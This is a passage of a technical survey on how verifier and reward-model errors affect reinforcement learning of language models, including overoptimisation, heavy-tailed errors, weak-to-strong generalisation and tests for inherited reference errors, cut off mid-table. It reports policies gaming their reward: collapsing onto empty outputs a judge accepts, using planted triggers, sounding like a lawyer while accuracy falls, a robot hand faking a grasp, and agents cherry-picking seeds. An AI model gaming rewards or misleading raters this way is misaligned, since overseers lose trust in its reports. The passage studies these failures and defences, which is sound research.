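Arunkumar and colleagues could partly predict these outcomes without training a model. They wrote pairs of explanations whose true scores they knew and counted how often each verifier scored the worse one higher. The padding-prone verifier did this in 21% of pairs, and the one that checked only the decision was no better than chance. They also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high or too low on average, because verifiers that scored too high did more damage for the same rate of wrong preferences. In ten repeat runs, training on the padding-prone verifier always led to a lower true score than training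 on the exact one, but the size of the loss varied and only seven of the differences exceeded two standard errors.

### How real verifiers err

Some verifiers mostly accept wrong answers and others mostly reject correct ones, depending on what they check and who wrote them. *Checking the Checkers* finds the following patterns.

**Rule-based answer checkers** compare a final answer with a key, and their errors are mostly rejections of correct answers. On MATH-500, one rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a *J* of 0.90. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, though they often differed from the key in language, format or notation. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of mathematically equivalent answers. Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers, and one accepted answers that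 were off by one whenever the correct value was 10,000 or more.

**Unit tests** err mostly by accepting wrong programs. On MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that more thorough tests rejected, although inspection showed that only about half of such programs were actually wrong. For 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated search found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. But 61.9% of the replacement tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected even the reference patch.

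**Judges** also tend to accept too much, like the one described earlier that accepted a third of wrong mathematics answers. So do judges that grade against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. Measured against a panel of stronger models, one weak judge had a false positive rate of 19.8% and a false negative rate of 4.4% on science questions. There are exceptions, such as the specially trained grader described earlier.

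Proof checkers come closest to an exact verifier, but they check only that a proof establishes its formal statement. If that statement mistranslates the original problem, a valid proof may not solve the problem.

The harm from these errors depends on whether the policy can learn to cause them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* distinguishes persistent errors from random ones that change on each attempt. The leaky Python tests discussed earlier produced persistent errors, because the same wrong program passed every time. Even so, the rewards for wrong programs did not grow over 800 steps of training. Exploiting a gap in one problem's tests usually doesn't help with another problem, so the model had no general trick to learn.

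Wrong answer keys have an intermediate effect. In work the survey summarises, Zhu and Kang replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of the keys lowered the average score on five mathematics tests by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points. The model could not trigger these errors with a keyword, but they reinforced mistakes it already tended to make.

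Faults in judges can be much easier to exploit, because one kind of output may work for every question. In one experiment in the survey, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same short text, which the judge accepted even though it answered nothing. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly onto outputs without an answer. Using a larger judge does not reliably prevent this, though it helped in an experiment by Plesner and colleagues. They trained Qwen3 8B on a judge's verdicts, and its best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising while the true score fell. Each of these two scores comes from a single run.

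### Why rates measured before training can mislead

A false positive rate is an average over a particular model's wrong answers. Suppose a verifier's only fault is to accept every output in a certain style, and 2% of the model's wrong answers are in that style. The false positive rate is 0.02 and *J* is 0.98, so random-error theory would predict almost normal training. If the model learns the style and uses it in 95% of its wrong answers, the same verifier has a false positive rate of 0.95 and a *J* of 0.05.

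A verifier with a lower error rate at the start of training can do more harm than one with a higher rate. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that their verifier accepted by keeping only those on one side of the correct value. This lowered the initial false positive rate, but training ended with worse results, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

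Some evidence suggests that the same drift occurs in real verifiers. When researchers trained a model against a weak judge with medical rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. The judge described earlier, which caught fewer wrong answers from stronger models, was not tested on a single model throughout training. *Checking the Checkers* notes that researchers have rarely measured this drift directly.

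A rising reward does not show that the model is improving, because the verifier may be accepting more wrong answers. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. At first it accepts 60% of the model's answers, and 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. Later it accepts 80%, and 40% of those are wrong. The reward has risen by 20 points, but the share of correct answers has fallen from 54% to 48%.

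Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no monitor can detect from the training record alone that a verifier is accepting wrong answers. They compare two possible worlds with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. The verifier returns the same rewards in both, so the policy changes in the same way and the records are identical. Any monitor must therefore raise an alarm equally often in both worlds. The proof assumes that the record contains no information about correctness except the verdicts. A person who reads the answers adds such information.

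For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the verdicts is guaranteed to reduce wrong accepted answers without also reducing correct ones. Moya and colleagues also show how wrong accepted answers can reinforce themselves, since the more common they are among the accepted answers, the more they influence the next training step.

### Which remedies work against which errors

| Remedy | Errors it was tested on | Result |
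|---|---|---|
| Correcting the signal with estimated error rates | Random errors, rejected formats | Helps, but fails on wrong keys that follow the model's own mistakes |
| A small model rechecks rejected answers | False negatives of rule-based checkers | Gains 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step |
| Retraining a judge on its known faults | Exploited judges | Prevented all eight collapses, but new faults remain |
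| Repairing the tests | Leaky unit tests | Fixing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly given reward |
| Using an exact verifier on some steps | Planted false positives | Prevents a plateau easily, but a collapse only with frequent use |
| Auditing some accepted answers | Wrong accepted answers | Fewer of these and more correct answers |

Correcting the training signal is similar to correcting a judge's score, and a version that uses both error rates has the same weakness when *J* is near zero. Developers also have to apply the correction after dividing by the group's standard deviation, because the division would otherwise cancel it. The correction assumes fixed error rates, so it doesn't protect against a policy that learns to trigger verifier errors.

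Training with a more accurate verifier does not always improve the model much. One answer checker was far more accurate than a common rule-based checker on a fixed set of answers, but training with it improved the model by only 0.8 points.

Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifier with the exact one. When they used the exact verifier on one step in ten, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything and gave no training signal, so the models learned almost entirely from the exact verifier.

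Since exact verifiers rarely exist outside such experiments, Moya and colleagues propose auditing a sample of accepted answers and using the results to adjust each training step. If the adjustment is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward, it makes the model less likely to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts and more likely to produce correct ones. In their test with a language model, it reversed a decline in correctness. Their theory assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, which is unrealistic for rule-based checkers.

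Only seven of the 58 surveyed studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. No remedy has worked against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used Qwen, so the evidence also depends heavily on one family of models.

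## Optimising against a learned reward model

Rules and tests can check a calculation or a program, but not whether a reply is helpful or well written. To score these qualities, developers train a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a request and a reply and outputs a single number. Training a language model to increase that number is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

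Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual way to fit a reward model. People compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. The reward model gives the replies scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a probability that people prefer the first:

probability = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

A lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible.

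Developers use the finished reward model in two ways. In *best-of-n selection*, the language model writes *n* replies and the user gets the one with the highest reward. In training, the reward replaces the verifier's verdict, and developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original policy.

A reward model's scores can be wrong for two reasons. The raters may prefer the worse reply, and the reward model may mispredict the raters' preferences, especially on replies unlike those they compared. Optimising against the reward model favours replies with high scores, and a reply can score highly because it is good or because an error raised its score.

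### The gold and proxy experiment

Measuring the damage requires knowing the true quality of replies at many stages of optimisation, and collecting that many human labels is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern the researchers call *overoptimisation*.

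They measured how far the policy had moved with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each reply, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is to write it than the original was, and average this over the new policy's replies. For best-of-*n* selection, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for *n* = 16 and 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

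best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The gold score starts at zero. The constant α describes its initial gain and β its later loss, and their fitted values differ between the two methods. Under the first formula, the score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

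Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the decline came later and the peak was higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Penalising KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early, and didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence.

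The gold model is itself an approximation, as one of the study's examples shows. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the table shows which reply a small proxy selected as *n* grew.

| Replies to choose from | Chosen reply | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
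| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The answer to the riddle is a sponge. The proxy wrongly scored a tornado above it, and the gold score fell. But the gold model was also wrong, since it scored the pothole above the sponge.

The experiment therefore measures only how far the proxy departs from its labels. It can't measure rater error, because there were no raters. The gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, so they may share errors that don't show up in the gold score. The gap between a reward model and human preferences could be larger than the one Gao and colleagues measured.

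*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with models from different families, using a Llama-based gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%. The paper's theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

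Aouad and colleagues then added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, and the growth followed nearly the same pattern. Because the noise was random, the result does not cover raters who consistently favour, say, confident answers.

Some methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimise, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. Its gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's replies.

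### Why the best-scoring reply disappoints

Selection favours positive errors even when the reward model has no bias. Suppose the quality of replies and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 replies has an expected reward of

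1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5

Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in reward, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's reward. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.25, compared with 1.77 if it had been chosen by true quality.

More generally, Gao and colleagues show that quality's share of the winning reward equals its share of the variance. If the error's standard deviation were 2, quality would account for only a fifth of the winning reward. The expected reward would rise to 3.9 and the expected quality would fall to 0.8.

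This effect makes the reward overestimate quality, but it can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. With *n* = 1,000 in the original example, the expected reward is 4.6 and the expected quality is 2.3, so quality is still rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the proxy scoring replies unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer replies were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may reward length well beyond the point where it helps.

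### When the error has a heavy tail

Independent errors can also make optimisation useless if extreme errors are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call an error *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. They prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of replies above a reward threshold approaches that of an ordinary reply as the threshold rises, because almost all of the highest rewards come from huge errors.

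To see how the tail of the error distribution matters, suppose half of all replies are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. Each reply's score is its quality plus an error, so a good reply needs an error above 9 to score above 10, and a bad one needs an error above 10. The table shows the share of good replies among those scoring above each threshold, for four kinds of error. Under the power law, the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³.

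| Reward above | Normal | Exponential | Power law | Normal, twice as wide for bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% | 25% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% | 0.5% |
| 10 | >99.9% | 73% | 58% | <0.1% |

Stricter selection keeps helping when errors are normally distributed, but the benefit levels off when they are exponential. Under the power law, the share of good replies falls back towards 50%, because an error above 9 is hardly more likely than one above 10. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that the same three patterns hold for best-of-*n* selection whenever quality has an upper limit.

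A KL penalty doesn't prevent this failure. Under the power law, one reply in a trillion has an error above 10,000. A policy that writes such replies 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by at least 10, while its average quality hardly changes. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.02, a tenth of the divergence produced by choosing the better of two replies.

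In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to replies whose probability has risen a lot. For the policy above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 13.8. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits the reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors. Best-of-*n* selection has a built-in limit because it can't make any reply more than *n* times as likely. Both limits restrict how much reward the policy can gain from errors, but neither ensures that quality improves.

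#### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, had roughly normally distributed scores on 16,000 language-model replies. They also searched for text that this model scored unusually highly. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it can't rule out more extreme errors.

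Under the theory, Gao and colleagues' gold score should not have fallen if errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors depend on quality, because the features that fool a reward model also make replies worse. One reader of the forum version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, objected that the theory has almost no predictive power without independence.

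The effect of optimisation depends heavily on how quality and error are related. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that if the two are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, optimisation keeps raising quality even when they are correlated. In a heavy-tailed example where large errors go with low quality, optimisation instead drives quality to its minimum.

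Gui and colleagues show that normal errors can also do this if they vary most on bad replies, as in the last column of the table. In that case, a good reply still beats a bad one in 67% of random pairs, so the reward model would look useful in an ordinary accuracy test. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about bad replies with widely varying scores.

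This kind of failure seems to be uncommon in practice. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by reward was less accurate than the average answer. All six were on MBPP+, a set of Python problems. One involved a Starling 7B reward model, whose scores are light-tailed, so light tails don't rule out this failure. The program that model scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than one chosen at random.

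### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. RewardBench 2, for example, contains 1,865 requests in six areas such as factuality, mathematics and safety. For most of them, the reward model must score the one good reply higher than three worse ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Accuracy predicts best-of-*n* results fairly well. Malik and colleagues report a strong correlation, and in Gui and colleagues' study, accuracy at ranking answers predicted where a limit on *n* would help about as well as their measure of the top scores did.

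The evidence is much weaker for training. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests. The one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy. Training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model made replies longer and longer, while their length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

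Malik and colleagues found that a policy can perform much worse when its reward model comes from a different base model, so the reward model with the highest benchmark score may be the wrong choice for a particular policy. Benchmarks also use a fixed set of replies, while training keeps producing new ones.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give another reason, which is that accuracy counts all errors equally. In their theory, errors on replies the policy almost never writes have little effect, and some errors even speed up learning. Suppose a policy writes an excellent reply (true reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 30% of the time and otherwise a bad one (0). The average reward is 0.16. In the simplest case, training pushes each reply up in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average:

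mediocre reply: 0.30 × (0.5 − 0.16) = 0.102

excellent reply: 0.01 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.008

Training on the true reward therefore favours the mediocre reply at first, and the policy can stay stuck on it for a long time. If a reward model wrongly gave the mediocre reply a reward of 0, training would make only the excellent reply more likely.

Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that weight errors by how much harm they do. These measures usually correlated better with the trained policy's quality, but the correlation could still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a higher correlation than other benchmarks for both best-of-*n* selection and training, though only for replies tailored to individual users.

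### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Averaging several reward models, like averaging a panel of judges, reduces only the errors they don't share. In the best-of-16 example, one model gave an expected quality of 1.25. Five models with independent errors would raise it to 1.61, close to the 1.77 from choosing by true quality. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, five models would give 1.40, and adding more could not raise it above 1.44.

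An uncertainty penalty goes further by lowering the score of a reply that the models disagree on or that is unlike the training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) derives bounds that favour this pessimistic selection over ordinary best-of-*n* in a simplified setting with normally distributed rewards. However, as with the ensemble of atomic models, disagreement can't reveal errors that all members share. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ensembles and pessimistic scoring reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and others (2023), who reported one of these experiments, state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

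### Raters who are misled

An ensemble of reward models trained on the same human comparisons cannot correct the errors that the raters share. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that people were training to grasp a ball. It learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp the ball, and the raters approved.

The best-of-16 example can include this second level of error. Suppose the raters' opinion is true quality plus an error, the reward model adds a second error, and quality and the two errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winning reply then has a reward of 3.1, a rater value of 2.0 and a true quality of 1.0. Asking the same raters to check the winning reply would therefore reveal only half of the overestimate.

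A policy trained on raters' approval could make this worse by learning what persuades them, just as policies learn to exploit a verifier. Detecting this requires evidence the raters did not have, such as whether a cited source exists or whether the robot can lift the ball.

### Following a second measure during training

Developers can check the policy by regularly scoring it with a measure they trust more than the reward, and looking for the point where the reward keeps rising but the second measure stops improving. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a clear case where a model trained on legal questions learned to sound like a lawyer. The table shows three early points in a 476-step run, with accuracy on 84 held-out questions.

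| Training step | Reward | Accuracy | Score for sounding like a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% | 0.890 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% | 0.916 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% | 0.937 |

The reward improved while accuracy fell by a third. By the end of training, the model had lost 43 points of accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously missed. Its answers were 86 words longer on average.

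The second measure needs enough test questions to detect a decline. With 84 questions, the margin of error on a single score is about 11 points, so the drop between steps 15 and 30 could have been due to chance. Testing every version of the policy on the same questions makes the comparison more precise.

Developers only need to find the peak approximately. Under Gao and colleagues' best-of-*n* formula, going 20% past the best distance loses only 4% of the gain, while going to twice the best distance loses all of it. If developers use the second measure to choose when to stop, they should confirm the result on fresh questions, because picking the highest of many noisy scores also selects for errors. Gui and colleagues did this for best-of-*n* by choosing a limit on *n* with half of their data and testing it on the other half. In the six combinations with inaccurate top answers, the limit raised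 the share of correct answers by 9 points compared with always choosing from 32.

If the trusted measure is expensive, developers can apply it to a sample. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) monitored 10% of its training replies with a gold model, about 51 of the 512 at each step, and found that frequent audits reduced the part of the reward that the gold score did not support.

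## Tests for whether a model has learned the reference's errors

A model that scores well against a reference may have learned the truth, or it may have learned to predict the reference, errors included. Both possibilities lead to the same output where the reference is right, so even thousands of such cases can't distinguish them. A test needs cases where the reference is wrong, which are usually few and hard to find.

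The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes an extreme version of this problem. A model predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions, some of which would tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever is really happening. The model's internal state may contain the information that the cameras are unreliable. Developers then train a second model to answer questions about the scene, using answers from people who watched the video. This second model could become a *direct translator*, which reports what the first model's state implies, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching would believe. The two give different answers only when people misjudge the scene, and in those cases the developers' labels are wrong.

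Developers can still get evidence from known errors in the reference, from other sources with different errors, and from relations that every correct answer must satisfy.

### Agreement on known errors

If an audit has already corrected part of the reference, the corrected items provide a direct test:

1. Collect items on which the reference was wrong, leaving out any that the model trained on.
2. Count how often the model gives the old wrong answer.
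3. Do the same for a control, a model of similar accuracy that never trained on this reference.
4. Compare the two rates, with a confidence interval for the difference.

If a model repeats the reference's errors on training items, that doesn't show it would make the same mistakes on new cases, because a network can memorise individual labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes networks that had fitted 99–100% of the wrong labels in their training data.

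The control is necessary because models share wrong answers for other reasons too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% on a set of questions about Colombian law. Some wrong options are tempting, and whoever wrote the answer key may have mistakenly chosen the same one. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so the control should be about as accurate as the model under test.

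Researchers without a suitable control can still use a better baseline than random guessing. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a permutation test that keeps each model's overall mix of wrong answers, so a shared preference for the first option does not count as evidence. The test does not account for a wrong option that is especially plausible on one particular question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does so by measuring how often the other models give the same wrong answer to that question.

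#### An example with word senses

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for a real case. The task is to choose which dictionary sense of a word fits a sentence. In a sentence about companies that won stakes in auctioned fields, the old answer key gave "field" the sense of cleared, enclosed land, but the right sense is an area with something valuable underground. Three lexicographers reviewed 363 suspicious items, and the review changed 211 labels.

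ConSeC and BEM are older systems that were trained on SemCor, a separate hand-labelled collection that uses the same dictionary. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 are general language models without that specialised training, although their training data may include the public labels.

| On the 211 corrected items | Old wrong answer | Corrected answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConSeC | 79 (37%) | 113 | 19 |
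| BEM | 79 (37%) | 95 | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 (8%) | 177 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 (2%) | 190 | 16 |

ConSeC repeated the old answer 29 percentage points more often than Claude, with a 95% interval of about 22 to 37 points, assuming the two counts are independent.

Part of this gap comes from how the items were chosen. A panel of models that included GPT-5.5 flagged items whose old labels they disputed, so GPT-5.5's count was almost certain to be low. Claude Fable 5 came out after the review and is the fairer control, but the selection probably favours it too, because language models tend to agree with each other.

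Claude also makes fewer mistakes of any kind, so this comparison uses only the items that each system got wrong by the corrected key. ConSeC's answer matched the old key on 79 of 98 such items (81%) and Claude's on 17 of 34 (50%). The gap is still 31 points, but the interval now runs from 12 to 49.

The best control is to retrain the same system on a better reference. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 words in SemCor, which changed 21% of the labels. They then retrained three older systems on the new labels and changed nothing else. The accuracy of one of these systems, BEM, rose from 77.7% to 81.1% on the standard test labels, and from 77.2% to 83.3% on a cleaner version of them. People had made both sets of test labels before the relabelling, so the gain isn't just agreement with GPT-5.5.

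The original labels had apparently taught the systems to choose a word's first dictionary sense, usually the most common one, too often. After retraining, accuracy rose by 12 to 18 points on words where a later sense is correct and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on words where the first sense is correct.

#### How many known errors does the test need?

If the control repeats 10% of the old answers and the model repeats 30%, about 60 corrected items give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model repeats only 15%, the test needs nearly 700. If 5% of the reference's answers are wrong, auditors would have to check about 1,200 random items to find 60 errors.

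Targeted searches find errors faster. In the word-sense study, more than half of the flagged items needed a correction. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* describes a method that searches 5,000 training examples in under half a minute, using only the trained network and its data. Given one wrong and one right label, it ranks the wrong one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. These searches can show what kinds of error a reference contains, but the test still needs fresh items.

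When models flag the items, the search misses any error that the models share with the reference. Using GraphCast to find errors in ERA5 has the same drawback. Researchers can avoid the search by planting faults in the reference, as in the arithmetic experiments, or by using software tests that are nearly impossible to pass honestly. But a planted fault shows only whether a model can learn that kind of error, not whether it has learned the reference's original errors.

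### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Researchers can study inherited errors in more detail when the reference is itself a model and they have the true labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up such experiments at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on true labels, and have it label new examples.
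2. Train a much stronger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one experiment on photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student closed 42% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model, or 7.6 of 18.3 percentage points.

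Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On 22 text classification tasks, the largest students often recovered over half of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% with supervisors closer to their own level. When predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, the task of a reward model, they usually recovered only about 10%.

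A student can beat its supervisor and still repeat most of its mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and the student agrees with 95% of its correct labels and 60% of its wrong ones. The student's accuracy is

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.785

A student model can be 8.5 points more accurate than its supervisor even if it has copied 60% of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues therefore also measured agreement separately for correct and incorrect labels. Overall, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them.

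The researchers then added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median share recovered on the text tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student still agreed with most of the correct labels but copied fewer of the wrong ones.

#### Which errors does the student copy?

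Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers built on a language model's internal features. They compared three kinds of wrong label:

- When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce its errors exactly, and it gained little over the supervisor.
- When the errors were random and equally frequent, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
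- When the labels contained both kinds, the student ended up close to the accuracy of the supervisor before the random errors were added. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

In an extreme version, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, so copying it required no skill. The share recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and it averaged only 0.046 even with the added confidence term.

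This limits what the main results show about human supervision. The students had never learned to imitate small models, but future models that learn from human text may be very good at predicting human mistakes. Burns and colleagues also note that the strong models had probably seen similar tasks in their original training, which may have made the right answers easier to recover.

The amount of training also matters. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward-model task often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three advantages that earlier theories give the student: early stopping, greater capacity to represent the task, and stronger or different constraints on its training.

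#### Theory and recent results

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show exactly which errors pass to the student in a simple case. The student learns to predict a number by combining a fixed set of patterns, and it has enough data to fit the supervisor as closely as those patterns allow. The supervisor's error then splits into a part that the patterns can represent and a part that they can't:

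supervisor's mean squared error = representable part + unrepresentable part

student's mean squared error = representable part + the part of the truth that the student can't represent

The student inherits the first part in full and filters out the second, so the supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine the student's. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

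*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's advantage over its supervisor is at least as large as their disagreement. Without such assumptions, the disagreement can be a misleading measure of how much the student has improved. Li and Cai construct two possible truths that are consistent with the same unlabelled data, supervisor and student. Under one, the student's squared error is 3 lower than the supervisor's, and under the other it is 1 higher. No analysis of the outputs can distinguish the two cases, but a limited number of true labels can.

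More recently, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student to predict which chat replies people prefer. On one dataset, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap, while nine AI agents working in parallel recovered 0.97 of it within five days.

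With a share of 0.97, the model can have inherited few errors on that data. But the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some of them cherry-picked random seeds, so the best score may be partly luck. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but not coding. The team also tried a third method on a production model, where the improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

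### Estimating errors from three sources

The third method estimates the supervisor's error rates without any true labels. *Triple collocation*, which Stoffelen introduced in 1998, similarly estimates the errors of three sources that measure the same physical quantity.

Write each measurement as the truth plus an error that averages zero, so *x*₁ = *t* + *e*₁, and likewise for *x*₂ and *x*₃. Multiply the first source's differences from the other two and take the average. The truth cancels out of both differences, which leaves

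E[(*x*₁ − *x*₂)(*x*₁ − *x*₃)] = E[*e*₁²] − E[*e*₁*e*₂] − E[*e*₁*e*₃] + E[*e*₂*e*₃]

If the three errors are uncorrelated, the last three terms are zero and the result is E[*e*₁²], the first source's error variance. Swapping the labels gives the other two. In terms of *D*₁₂, the mean squared difference between sources 1 and 2, and so on, the same estimate is

error variance of source 1 = (*D*₁₂ + *D*₁₃ − *D*₂₃) / 2

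#### How a shared error misleads the method

Suppose the sources are a model, the reference it trained on and an independent measurement. Each has a true error variance of 1, but the model has learned part of the reference's error, so the model's and the reference's errors have a covariance of 0.6.

| | True error variance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
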